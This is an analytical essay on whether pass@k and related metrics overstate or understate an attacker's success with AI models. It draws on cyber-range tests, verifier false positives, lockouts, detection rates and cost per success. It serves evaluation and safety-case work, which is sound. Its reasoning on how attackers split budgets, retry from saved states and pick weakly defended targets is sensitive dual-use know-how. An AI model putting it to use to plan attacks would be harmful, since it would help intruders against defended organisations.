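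If a model's success rate were 7.2% at every milestone, it would fail all forty runs 5% of the time, so forty failures aren't enough to reject that rate at the 5% level. At that rate, a single full attempt would succeed 1 time in 37,000. With ten tries at each milestone from a saved state, the chance of completing the task would be 7.7%, and with a hundred it would be 99.8%.

These figures agree with *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, which also gets 7.2%. It finds that when progress is saved, the forty failures are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the risk is below 1% for at most twelve tries. Those twelve tries are a total across all milestones, whereas the illustration allows ten tries at each milestone and no transfers between them. An attacker who could divide forty tries among the milestones as needed would have a 33% chance of success instead of 7.7%. The Gemini models' true success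 rates may still have been zero.

Milestone tests can still save a great deal of work. An evaluator needs 585 failed runs to bound an attacker's chance of success at 5% over ten attempts at a single task. If the task has four compulsory milestones and the attacker gets ten tries at each from a saved state, twelve failed runs per milestone, or 48 in all, are enough for the same bound. The saving depends on the assumption that the attacker has to pass all four milestones, so one unforeseen shortcut could undo it.

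### A 32-step attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on a much longer chain. Its simulated company network, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would take 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. It averaged 22 steps across all ten attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never finished.

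AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10, one more than Digital Watch had reported. With so few runs, completion counts alone can't establish that the newer Mythos Preview was better than the earlier one. If both versions had the same true success rate, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 37% of the time. But the newer version also finished 3 of 10 attempts at AISI's other simulated network, which no model had completed before.

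In that second network, which represents an industrial control system, the earlier version had got stuck in the ordinary office computers that lead to the industrial equipment. AISI warned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking the equipment. Starting the model from a prepared state further along in the attack might have settled the question.

To complete all 32 equally hard, independent steps in 30% of its attempts, a model has to pass each step about 96% of the time. That rate includes retries, because a failed action doesn't end an attempt. The model keeps whatever access it has gained and can keep trying until it reaches its limit on tokens, the units of text it reads and writes. One attempt at the network can therefore contain many saved-state retries. The model also has to judge its progress from the network's responses, since AISI's software reported only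 whether it had completed the whole task.

This helps explain why the token budget matters so much. Suppose a model passes each of the 32 steps 30% of the time per try. With five tries per step, it would finish the attack 0.3% of the time, with ten 40%, and with twenty 97%. Real steps differ in difficulty, so the real success rate should rise more gradually with extra tries.

AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper on the same two networks, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each tenfold increase in computing power improved their performance by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

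An attacker with a fixed budget can spend it on one long attempt or several short ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that dividing the budget among parallel attempts helped most on tasks that only require an answer, such as exam questions. It helped least where a model works in a computing environment that preserves its earlier changes. The saved-state formula would predict this, because each new attempt starts without the progress made in the others. The Last Ones also preserves changes, but the paper left it out of some detailed comparisons, so the finding may not fully apply to it.

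By the end of 2026, the best models could get through AISI's "Zero Energy" network, a harder test with stronger defences and no deliberately planted route for the attacker, without retries. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it was able to complete (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With 12 successes in 12 runs, the 95% lower confidence limit on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is about 78%.

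Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The technical non-expert in Goemans and colleagues' template has $1,000 to spend, enough for five runs at the lower price. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, as is appropriate when testing an inability claim. But a router fault gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, and no security staff were watching the network. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, a British cybersecurity official says the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

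AISI has also described a five-step attack outside its simulated networks, in which an ordinary user of a computing system could exploit a configuration error to reach other people's data. AISI reports that one model found the attack for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

### When steps affect one another

Multiplying success rates assumes that passing one step doesn't change the chance of passing the next. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues describe an extreme exception, in which a hidden factor makes every try in an attack succeed or every try fail. The factor might be whether the attacker's prompt suits the model. If 7.2% of prompts do, a test of separate milestones, with a new prompt for every run, finds a 7.2% success rate at each. But a complete attempt also succeeds 7.2% of the time, or 1 in 14, instead of the 1 in 37,000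 that multiplication gives. After a failure, retrying the step with the same prompt would be useless, while starting again with a new one would work 1 time in 14. Forty failures in the test are equally likely whether the steps are independent or share a hidden factor, so the evaluator cannot tell which is true.

Milder differences between runs have a similar effect. Suppose half of all runs start well and pass each of 32 steps 99% of the time, while the other half pass each step 90% of the time. Overall, 38% of runs finish. An evaluator who used the average rate of 94.5% for every step would predict 16%.

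The estimate can instead be too high when an agent starts a later milestone from better work than it would have produced itself. In one task in the critique of DeepMind's method, only seven of a hundred runs passed the first milestone, and all seven had produced poor work. The true success rate for the complete task was 1%, but the researchers' estimate rose to 4.3% when they started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead of the model's own.

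When some steps are much harder than others, a model is less likely to complete the whole attack than its average success rate per step would suggest. If it succeeds 98% of the time on 31 steps and 10% of the time on one, the average is 95%, which would imply about a 21% chance of completing all 32, but the actual chance is 5%. A hard step like this could explain why Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones. If all steps were equally hard and each run stopped at its first failure, an average of 16 completed steps would correspond to about two completions in ten runs. Zero completions would still occur about 9% of the time by chance, so the evidence for a hard step is suggestive at most.

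### Does failure come at a constant rate?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler account of long tasks in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then falls exponentially with the length of the task. For a task of length T, the success rate is 2^(−T/h), where h is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on those about a seventieth as long.

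Under this model, an attempt at a task ten half-lives long has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success. An attacker who notices each failure immediately and starts over would need about 1,480 half-lives of work on average to finish. If the attacker can save progress after every half-life and resume from there, the average falls to about 14. A low success rate on a long task is therefore little reassurance if an attacker can split the task into shorter ones and check each result.

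Ord found that the model fitted METR's results on software tasks fairly well, but he left open whether it would apply to other kinds of work. AISI's cyber results offer weak support. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks that AI models could complete was doubling every eight months at both 50% and 80% success rates. Ord's model predicts equal doubling times because the task lengths at those two success rates stay in the same ratio, but so would any other curve whose shape stayed the same as AI models improved.

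Other AISI results fit less well. GPT-5.5 finished the 20-hour network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which implies a half-life of about 11.5 hours. At that half-life, it should solve an eight-hour task about 62% of the time, and six such tasks in a row only about 6% of the time. AISI has six hacking tasks longer than eight hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and the sixth on every attempt once AISI removed a 2.5-million-token limit. The comparison isn't conclusive, because ten runs of the network attack are compatible with a true success rate as high as 65%, and many of the task lengths are experts' estimates. But it suggests that a single half-life can't describe a model's performance on both isolated hacking problems and a chain of attacks across a network.

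The failure rate may also change during a task. McFadyen and colleagues cite studies in which models performed worse on longer runs, and early errors can accumulate, as they did in the critique's outlier. But an agent may also learn about its target during the attack. In the Zero Energy runs, according to Help Net Security, the models combined information from several systems and built or repaired their own tools. If early discoveries make later steps easier, an evaluator who assumes that the failure rate from the first hours holds for the rest of the attack will underestimate the model's chance of finishing.

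## When does pass@k overstate or understate a persistent attacker?

Pass@k may understate a persistent attacker's chance of success because it treats every attempt as a fresh start, while an agent can carry what it learns about its target from one attempt into the next. It may also overstate that chance, because it counts an attempt as a success whenever the evaluator's scoring program marks it as one, even if an attacker without that program could not have told it from a failure.

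### Telling a success from a failure

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan 2024, first titled *Inference Scaling fLaws*) distinguishes ranking, which compares attempts and keeps the best, from verification, which accepts or rejects each attempt separately. Brown and colleagues found that ranking soon stops improving with more attempts. Verification seems to have no such limit, since the attacker can keep generating attempts until one passes.

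This works well if the verifier is perfect, like the software that checks formal mathematical proofs, but most verifiers make mistakes. If a verifier rejects a correct attempt (a false negative), the attacker can usually make up for it with more attempts. Accepting a wrong attempt (a false positive) is worse for the attacker, who stops searching and acts on something that doesn't work.

Suppose each attempt has probability p of being correct and probability q of being wrong but passing the check, and that the verifier accepts every correct attempt. An attacker who makes up to k attempts and acts on the first one that passes succeeds with probability

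p / (p + q) × (1 − (1 − p − q)^k).

The part in large brackets is the chance that at least one attempt passes, and it approaches 1 as k grows. The attacker's chance of success therefore never exceeds p / (p + q), however large k is. The table shows the effect for a model that is correct 1% of the time.

| Attempts | No false positives (pass@k) | 0.1% of attempts are false positives | 1% are | 10% are |
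|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 6.3% |
| 100 | 63% | 61% | 43% | 9.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 91% | 50% | 9.1% |

A verifier's false positives hardly matter over a few attempts unless they are common, but over a thousand attempts, even one that wrongly accepts one attempt in a hundred halves the attacker's chance of success.

The formula assumes that the attacker can act on only one result. An attacker who can freely try every accepted result on the real target will find out which ones work, so the ceiling no longer applies.

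False positives can also mislead evaluators. If a model can't do a task at all but the scoring program wrongly accepts 1% of its attempts, the evaluator will report a pass@100 of about 63%.

### How much false positives matter in practice

Stroebl and colleagues measured the problem on two collections of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used each collection's standard tests as the verifier, then checked whether programs were really correct with a much larger set of hidden tests written by other researchers. For most models, Stroebl's team drew at least 200 attempts per task on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

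Weaker models more often produced false positives, which are incorrect programs that pass the standard tests. For some of these models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. A developer who compares a weak model's pass@k with a strong model's pass@1 may therefore exaggerate what the weak model offers to someone who has only the standard tests.

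Stroebl and colleagues then added a penalty for acting on a wrong program. When the penalty was four times the value of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they examined, even if computing was free. Further attempts made the user worse off because a model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. The effect was much weaker for some model families than for others, and the researchers could not explain why.

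A false positive does an attacker almost no harm if the exploit fails on the attacker's own computer, but an exploit that fails on a monitored server may alert the server's owner. The experiments covered only coding and used models that are now old, so their estimates of the best number of attempts should not be applied to attacks. The ceiling, however, follows from arithmetic and applies to any model.

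Later research has mostly been about how to work within that ceiling. According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), most studies of best-of-n still assumed an accurate verifier, which people rarely have in practice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proposes measuring a verifier's errors to decide how far to rely on it. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (2026) notes that earlier studies report or predict the gains from extra attempts but do not certify them. A developer who argues that attackers could not recognise a model's successes would need to measure the errors of the kind of verifier the attackers would have.

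Stronger models still produce false positives. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six recent models 12 or 24 hours per task to improve software for training and running AI systems. On one task, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both submitted code that passed the public tests but did a calculation in a different order from the one the task required. A separate automated review caught the error. An attacker might not care about the order as long as the code worked, so what counts as a false positive depends on what the attacker wants.

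### Software and laboratories

Intruders can usually tell when an attack has worked, so Wei and colleagues say that cybersecurity tasks inherently have perfect verifiers. This is true of capture-the-flag challenges, but in a real attack, an exploit that works on the attacker's copy of a program may fail against a target running another version. The attacker usually learns of the failure quickly, though, so false positives are unlikely to make pass@k a serious overestimate.

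In biology, a model can write a hundred plans in an afternoon, but testing one may take weeks and use up scarce materials. The number of laboratory tests an attacker can run then limits them more than the number of plans the model can write. Suppose 2% of a model's plans would work and the attacker can test five. If the attacker can't tell good plans from bad ones, the chance that at least one test succeeds is 9.6%, even if the model writes thousands of plans. The same model's pass@100 is 87%, which overstates this attacker's chance of success.

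Even a rough check raises the attacker's chance of success considerably. If the attacker knows someone who would approve 90% of the workable plans and only 10% of the others, about 16% of the approved plans would work, and five tests would give a 57% chance of success. The attacker would need about 43 plans on average to get five approved. The better the attacker can screen extra answers, the more they help, and a novice may be almost unable to screen them.

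The best evidence on novices comes from a randomised trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave half of them only internet access and the other half internet access plus leading AI models. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

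So few people finished that the trial can't settle whether AI helped. The organisers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. After seeing the results, the researchers designed an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

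The trial ran from June to August 2025, mostly with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and its results may not hold for later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate. Participants could ask questions and repeat the physical work without limit, but the trial didn't test resampling, since it didn't vary how many answers they drew to the same question.

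The study offers some indirect evidence about verification. In the task that required participants to choose and assemble pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and wrong materials, and the AI group requested the right materials about as often as the group without AI. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer. If so, a hundred more answers would have helped them little. People who used the models more were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, which fits this explanation, but those who were struggling may have asked more questions.

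### Learning from failure

Pass@k can also understate an attacker's chances, because an attacker who can recognise failures can learn from them. Suppose the first attempt has a 5% chance of success, and the attacker learns enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance by five percentage points. The attacker then has a 56% chance of succeeding within five attempts and a 97% chance within ten. An evaluator who ran independent attempts at the original 5% would report a pass@5 of 23% and a pass@10 of 40%.

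Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could gain by changing an agent between attempts. They used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an openly available model, on three collections of hacking challenges: NYU CTF, Cybench and InterCode CTF, which comes from a competition for high-school students. By default, they ran each challenge 12 times. Their hypothetical attacker had a budget of eight hours on an H100 GPU, costing less than $36, and could not use a stronger model or any outside help.

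On 36 challenges from InterCode CTF, the unmodified agent solved 58% on an average attempt. The best use of the budget improved this by more than 40% "relative to the baseline", which implies a success rate of at least 81%. The baseline is pass@1, but the improved agent could try each challenge repeatedly. Part of the gain therefore comes from counting more attempts, so the total doesn't show how much the agent learned.

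A comparison between two kinds of retry is more informative. In plain resampling, the agent starts again each time with the same instructions. In iterative prompt refinement, the model reviews its last failed attempt and revises its own instructions before trying again. The budget covered up to 33 plain attempts at 20 rounds of interaction each, or at most 15 refined ones. Refinement still had the higher success rate.

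Wei and colleagues conclude that pass@k from repeated sampling does not fully capture the threat an agent poses. One reason may be that a fresh start often fails in the same way. They saw agents get stuck repeating the same command, and more time within an attempt did not always help. But the comparison between refinement and resampling covers only one model and 36 practice challenges. It shows that learning from failure can matter, but the size of the advantage may differ considerably for a stronger model or a real target.

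Another of their experiments gives a reason not to assume that every improvement raises pass@k. They trained the model further on 33 of its own successful attempts. Moderate training improved its results on new challenges at every number of attempts they tried. With twice as much training, the model did better on single attempts at the challenges it had trained on, but its attempts became more alike and it gained less from retries. The longer training might therefore suit an attacker who expects only one chance, but not one who can try many times.

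Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number and length of attempts until results stop improving, and show that they have done so. This would remove one source of underestimation, but it would not account for an attacker who changes the prompt after each failure, unless the evaluators do the same.

### One long attempt or several short ones?

An attacker with a fixed budget also has to decide how long each attempt should be. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the budget for 33 attempts of 20 rounds would have covered only five attempts of 50 rounds. RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compared AI agents with human experts on open-ended research engineering under different time budgets. More recent studies use agents that can work for a day or longer, and their findings conflict on whether an attacker should let an agent run that long.

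*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to compare a longer session with more independent attempts. Suppose one person keeps the best of n independent attempts and another keeps the best of m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any one of them, so the first person wins with probability n / (n + m). On the Elo scale, which converts win rates into ratings in chess, a tenfold increase in attempts is therefore worth exactly 400 points. If a session ten times longer gains more than 400 points, the agent is making good use of its earlier work. If it gains less, the extra computing would be better used for fresh attempts.

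Liu and colleagues applied this test to four coding agents on 14 problems with no known best solution, and let each session run to 100 million tokens. Several agents gained faster than the yardstick at first, but by the largest budgets all four had fallen below it in the results combined across all problems. On a shape-packing puzzle, they also compared ways of dividing 100 million tokens among sessions of one model, Kimi K2.7, and three sessions did best. Based on the ratings, the result of three sessions would beat that of one long session about 82% of the time and that of ten short ones about 89% of the time.

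An agent may commit early to an approach and then find it increasingly hard to abandon. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports a slowdown on one machine learning task, where doubling an agent's time from six hours to twelve raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. The score would have had to rise by about 3.4 points to justify the extra time, so keeping the best of several six-hour attempts was the better choice.

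By contrast, Hu and colleagues found that one long run usually beat the best of several shorter runs with the same total computing time. They gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 six tasks and compared one run of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter runs. The long run won nine of the 12 comparisons, including all six with Astra but only three of the six with Opus 5.5. The best of four short runs averaged 102.6% of the long run's score on tasks that involved a single operation, but only 77.3% on tasks that involved a whole training or serving system.

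These results are compatible if tasks differ in what limits an agent. The table gives two hypothetical cases for an attacker with 12 hours of computing. In the first, each attempt needs two hours of preparation and then has a 10% chance of success every hour. In the second, attempts need no preparation, but half of them start with an approach that can never work.

| Use of 12 hours | Two hours of preparation | Half of attempts start badly |
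|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 12 hours | 65% | 36% |
| Two attempts of 6 hours | 57% | 41% |
| Four attempts of 3 hours | 34% | 44% |

Complex systems probably resemble the first case, because an agent has to understand how the parts interact before it can improve anything. McFadyen and colleagues found that parallel attempts help least where an environment preserves earlier changes, which is consistent with this. All the 2026 comparisons of long and short runs described here used engineering or optimisation tasks in which agents got frequent scores, so they are only a rough guide to attacks, where an agent may never get a score.

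The disagreement matters less to an evaluator than it might seem, because an attacker can choose whichever length works best for the task, while an evaluator who tests only one length will sometimes pick the wrong one. When both have the same budget, that mistake can only make pass@k too low. The attacker may also supply some of the learning that the agents lack. Liu and colleagues found that the strongest human contestants in programming competitions kept improving for days after AI agents had levelled off on the same problem. A skilled person who reads the failures and redirects the agent might therefore gain more from later attempts than the agent would alone.

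### Which way the error runs

Pass@k can overstate or understate a real attacker's chance of success. It is accurate when the attacker makes k attempts under the evaluator's conditions, recognises any success and learns nothing from failure. It is too high when wrong results look right or when each one takes a lot of time or money to test. It is too low when attackers can adapt after a failure or divide their budget better than the evaluator did.

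Pass@k overstates an attacker's chance of success if they can't tell which attempts worked, and can understate it if they can tell and learn from their failures. With the model that succeeds 5% of the time on a first attempt and has a pass@10 of 40%, an attacker who can't judge the results and has to pick one of ten at random succeeds 5% of the time. An attacker who recognises every result, and whose chance of success rises by five percentage points after each failure, succeeds within ten attempts 97% of the time.

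Pass@k is therefore most likely to understate a persistent attacker's chance of success in software exploitation, at least where the attacker can practise on a copy of the target, and to overstate it for a novice working in a biology laboratory. Either could be wrong, because a server that locks out intruders may allow no second attempt, and a specialist can screen a model's biological plans before anyone tests them. But a developer who reports a low pass@k for hacking can't assume that an attacker's chance of success is no higher, even if the evaluators made as many attempts as the attacker will.

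## Which metric matches which threat?

Pass@k assumes that after each failure the attacker can try again on the same terms. That holds when the target is a program on the attacker's own computer, but often not when it is a server that somebody else is defending.

### Targets that remember failed attempts

Wei and colleagues distinguish stateful from non-stateful environments. In a stateful environment, earlier actions have effects that the attacker can't undo. For example, a login page may lock an account after several wrong passwords, or a website may block an attacker's address after a suspicious query. In a non-stateful environment, the attacker can restore the starting conditions or work on identical copies. For example, someone taking apart a program file on their own machine can fail repeatedly without changing the file.

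They measure success by pass@1 for stateful targets, where they assume the attacker has only one chance, and by pass@k for non-stateful ones. They also call for assessing the risk to each separately. If each attempt has a low chance of success, the same test result could suggest that a guarded server is safe but a downloaded file is not.

This is better than using one metric for every threat, but most real targets lie somewhere between stateful and non-stateful. The paper puts password guessing in both categories, with a login page that locks accounts as stateful and malware that guesses passwords for network services as non-stateful. The difference depends on how the target's owner has configured it, so an evaluator who knows only the type of attack can't tell which metric applies. Even a strict login page usually allows a few mistakes. If it locks after five failures and the model has a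 10% chance of success on each attempt, the attacker's overall chance is 41%.

A single attack may combine a step the attacker can retry with one they can't. Suppose an attacker must write an exploit, which works 2% of the time and which they can test on a copy of the target, and then use it on the real server, which works 60% of the time and allows one try. An attacker who tries each step once has a 1.2% chance of success, but one who makes up to 200 attempts at the exploit before touching the server has a 59% chance. The right measure is therefore pass@200 for the first step multiplied by pass@1 for the second. Wei and colleagues expect attackers of stateful targets to study the target, build a copy and improve their agent on it before making their one real attempt. A pass@1 score for an agent without that practice therefore underestimates these attackers' chance of success.

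Evaluators rarely observe what a failed attempt does to a target. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes a benchmark that uses real phones, databases and network services with their usual defences in place. The devices reset to the same configuration between runs, which allows fair comparisons between models but also makes every target non-stateful for the purposes of the test. Irregular mentions alerts and rate limits only as possible additions. Wei and colleagues used the same practice challenges for their stateful and non-stateful categories and changed only the scoring.

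### When a failure may end the campaign

The cases in between need one more number, the probability d that a failed attempt ends the attacker's campaign, for instance because the target's owner notices it and shuts the attacker out. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and nothing except detection limits retries. Let P be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. The first attempt succeeds with probability p. With probability (1 − p)(1 − d) it fails without ending the campaign, which leaves the attacker where they started, with chance P of eventual success. Therefore

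P = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)P,

and solving for P gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)d).

If every failure ends the campaign, d is 1 and the formula gives p, which is pass@1. If no failure ends it, d is 0 and the attacker eventually succeeds, which matches pass@k with unlimited k.

| Success rate per attempt | d = 1% | d = 10% | d = 50% | d = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 50% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
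| 10% | 92% | 53% | 18% | 10% |
| 50% | 99% | 91% | 67% | 50% |

When the success rate per attempt, p, is low, the attacker's odds of success are roughly p to d, where d is the chance that a failed attempt ends the campaign. At p = 1%, pass@1 is a good approximation only if most failures end the campaign. If one failure in ten does, the attacker has about a 9% chance of succeeding, which is nine times pass@1 but far below the 63% at pass@100.

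Budget has little effect on this attacker's chance of success. At p = 1% and d = 10%, the campaign lasts about nine attempts on average, and an attacker who can afford thirty already has 97% of the chance of success that unlimited attempts would give.

The formula needs an estimate of d for the targets that attackers would choose. An average over all targets can mislead badly. Suppose p = 1%, and d is 1% for half of all targets and 50% for the other half. Putting the average d of 25.5% into the formula gives a success chance of 3.8%. But an attacker who picks a target at random has a 26% chance, and one who can recognise the weaker targets has a 50% chance.

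Assuming a constant d can also make the estimate too high, because a first failure may make defenders more alert. If the first failure ends the campaign with probability 10%, the second with probability 20% and so on, an attacker with p = 1% succeeds 3.6% of the time, compared with 9% if d stays at 10%.

A developer can include d in an inability argument about misuse, since a target's own defences aren't safeguards on the model. But the developer then needs evidence about those defences, and current tests provide little. AISI is adding active defences to its simulated networks, which could produce the first useful estimates.

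### Many attackers and many targets

An attacker who is shut out of one network can try another. The relevant metric is then the expected number of successes, which is the total number of attempts multiplied by p, the average success rate across all attempts. This holds however the attempts are divided among attackers and targets.

Suppose p is 1% and d is 50%, so the attacker breaks into each target with probability 2%. Across a thousand such targets, the attacker makes about 1,980 attempts and breaks into about twenty. Even if every target shuts the attacker out after one failure, a thousand attempts produce ten successes on average. Pass@1 correctly describes the risk to any one organisation, but using it for the risk to all of them together would be a serious mistake.

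The same applies to many attackers. If 200 people each make five attempts at p = 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of succeeding at least once, and the expected total is ten successes. A developer who considers only one typical attacker would conclude that the model probably can't help, which is true for most of the 200 but misses the successes expected across the group.

One of Anthropic's tests resembles this case. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes running the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points in about a thousand open-source projects. The model took full control of the program's execution in ten fully patched targets, or about one entry point in 700. Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, did not do this on any target. At Mythos Preview's success rate, an evaluator who tried only a handful of targets would probably see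 no successes and could mistake that for inability. However, the targets were isolated copies without defenders, and taking control of someone's computer would require further steps.

The expected number of successes doesn't depend on whether the attempts are independent, but the risk of a disaster does. Suppose a thousand organisations run the same software, and there is a 1% chance that a model's exploit works on all of them and a 99% chance that it works on none. The expected number of successes is ten, the same as if each attempt had an independent 1% chance, but the actual number is either zero or a thousand. The expected number may be enough for ordinary fraud, where losses add up, but a safety case about catastrophes also needs the probability of the worst outcome.

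Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that many organisations have relied on "attacker scarcity", the assumption that skilled attackers are too few to bother with them. A company of fifty people may be safe today only because experts have more valuable targets. If AI lowers the cost per target, attackers can afford to include it. Irregular also expects the increase in attacks to overwhelm the people who investigate alerts. If so, d would fall as the number of attempts rises, and both changes would favour the attacker. The argument is plausible, but Irregular offers no measurements of either effect, and a security company has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

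### When money is the main obstacle

If failures have no consequences and the attacker can recognise success, cost is the main limit on retries. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* therefore proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all runs divided by the number that succeeded. If an average run costs c and a fraction p of runs succeed, this is c/p.

Irregular gives two examples from its own tests of a leading model. On a challenge about misused cryptography, the model succeeded 1.7% of the time at $3.81 per run, or $224 per success. On a harder challenge, which involved moving between machines and exploiting a known vulnerability, it succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 per run, or $965 per success. The second challenge had a higher success rate but cost over four times as much per success. Irregular concludes that evaluators should treat a challenge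 as practically solved when the success rate is low but the cost is manageable.

At low success rates, an attacker who spends the expected cost per success has about a 63% chance of succeeding, and needs to spend about three times as much for a 95% chance. The technical non-expert in Goemans and colleagues' template has $1,000, which can pay for 24 runs at the harder challenge, with a 64% chance of success, or 262 runs at the cryptography challenge, with a 99% chance.

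The figures may also be very uncertain. A 4.16% success rate could come from one success in 24 runs. If it did, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be anywhere from about $190 to $38,000. Reports should therefore give the number of successes alongside cost figures.

If every run fails, the evaluator can't calculate a cost per success but can set a lower limit on it. After n failed runs, the 95% upper limit on the per-run success rate p is about 3/n, so the average cost per success is at least about a third of what the evaluator spent. Spending $10,000 on failed runs supports a claim that a success would cost at least $3,300 on average, while spending $2 supports a limit of 67 cents. Irregular compares the same two amounts to argue that evaluators should say how much they spent before giving up.

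The cost also depends on how long evaluators let each run continue. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and Irregular, found that the cost per success on difficult challenges fell and then rose as the token limit increased. Few runs have time to succeed under a low limit, while most of the extra spending under a very high limit goes on runs that have already gone wrong. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and every run cost less than $60. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

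An attacker's best token limit can depend on whether they can retry. AISI suggests that a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If a run costs 40 cents at the lower limit and $10 at the higher one, a success costs an average of $8 with short runs and $33 with long ones. An attacker who can retry freely would choose the short runs, while one who gets a single chance would pay for the long run.

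The same approach can cover targets that shut attackers out. Suppose an attacker who loses a target can find another at a cost of s. The cost per success becomes

(c + (1 − p)ds) / p.

If each run costs $1 and has a 1% chance of success, d = 50%, and replacement targets cost $10, detection raises the cost of a success from $100 to $595 on average, but this attacker can still succeed.

Cost per success is a poor measure when failure has consequences that money can't repair. Irregular's example is a skilled group, often working for a state, that wants access to one specific system. A failed attempt may alert the defenders, permanently close that route into the system or cause a diplomatic incident. Such a group can easily afford more runs, so a low cost per success hardly changes what it can do.

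The cost of solving a challenge also changes over time. Irregular warns that a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year, and suggests publishing token counts so that readers can recalculate the cost. But newer models don't always cost less per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's average cost per success was similar to GPT-5.5's or slightly higher.

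### A thousand runs for one vulnerability

Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much the cost depends on what counts as a success. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview the source code in an isolated environment and asked it to find a vulnerability. To keep agents from finding the same flaws repeatedly, they assigned each one a different file, starting with the files the model had rated most promising.

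About a thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total. The most serious discovery was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash OpenBSD machines remotely. The run that found it cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues caution that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. If only that flaw counts as a success, the cost per success was up to $20,000, about 400 times the cost of the successful run. If the several dozen other findings also count, the cost per success falls to a few hundred dollars.

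An attacker with $1,000 could have paid for about fifty of the thousand runs. If the successful run was equally likely to come at any point in the sequence, there was a 5% chance that those fifty would include it. Starting with the most promising files should have improved these odds. But the runs were not repeated attempts at one task, so one in a thousand isn't an estimate of p for that flaw. An agent assigned to the same file again might find the flaw most of the time.

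The search also depended on a good verifier. For memory errors, a standard tool detects whether a crash is real. Carlini and colleagues spent about $10,000 on several hundred runs against the video software FFmpeg and saw no false positives. They had no comparable check for flaws in a program's logic, so the cost of finding one has to include the expert's time as well as the computing.

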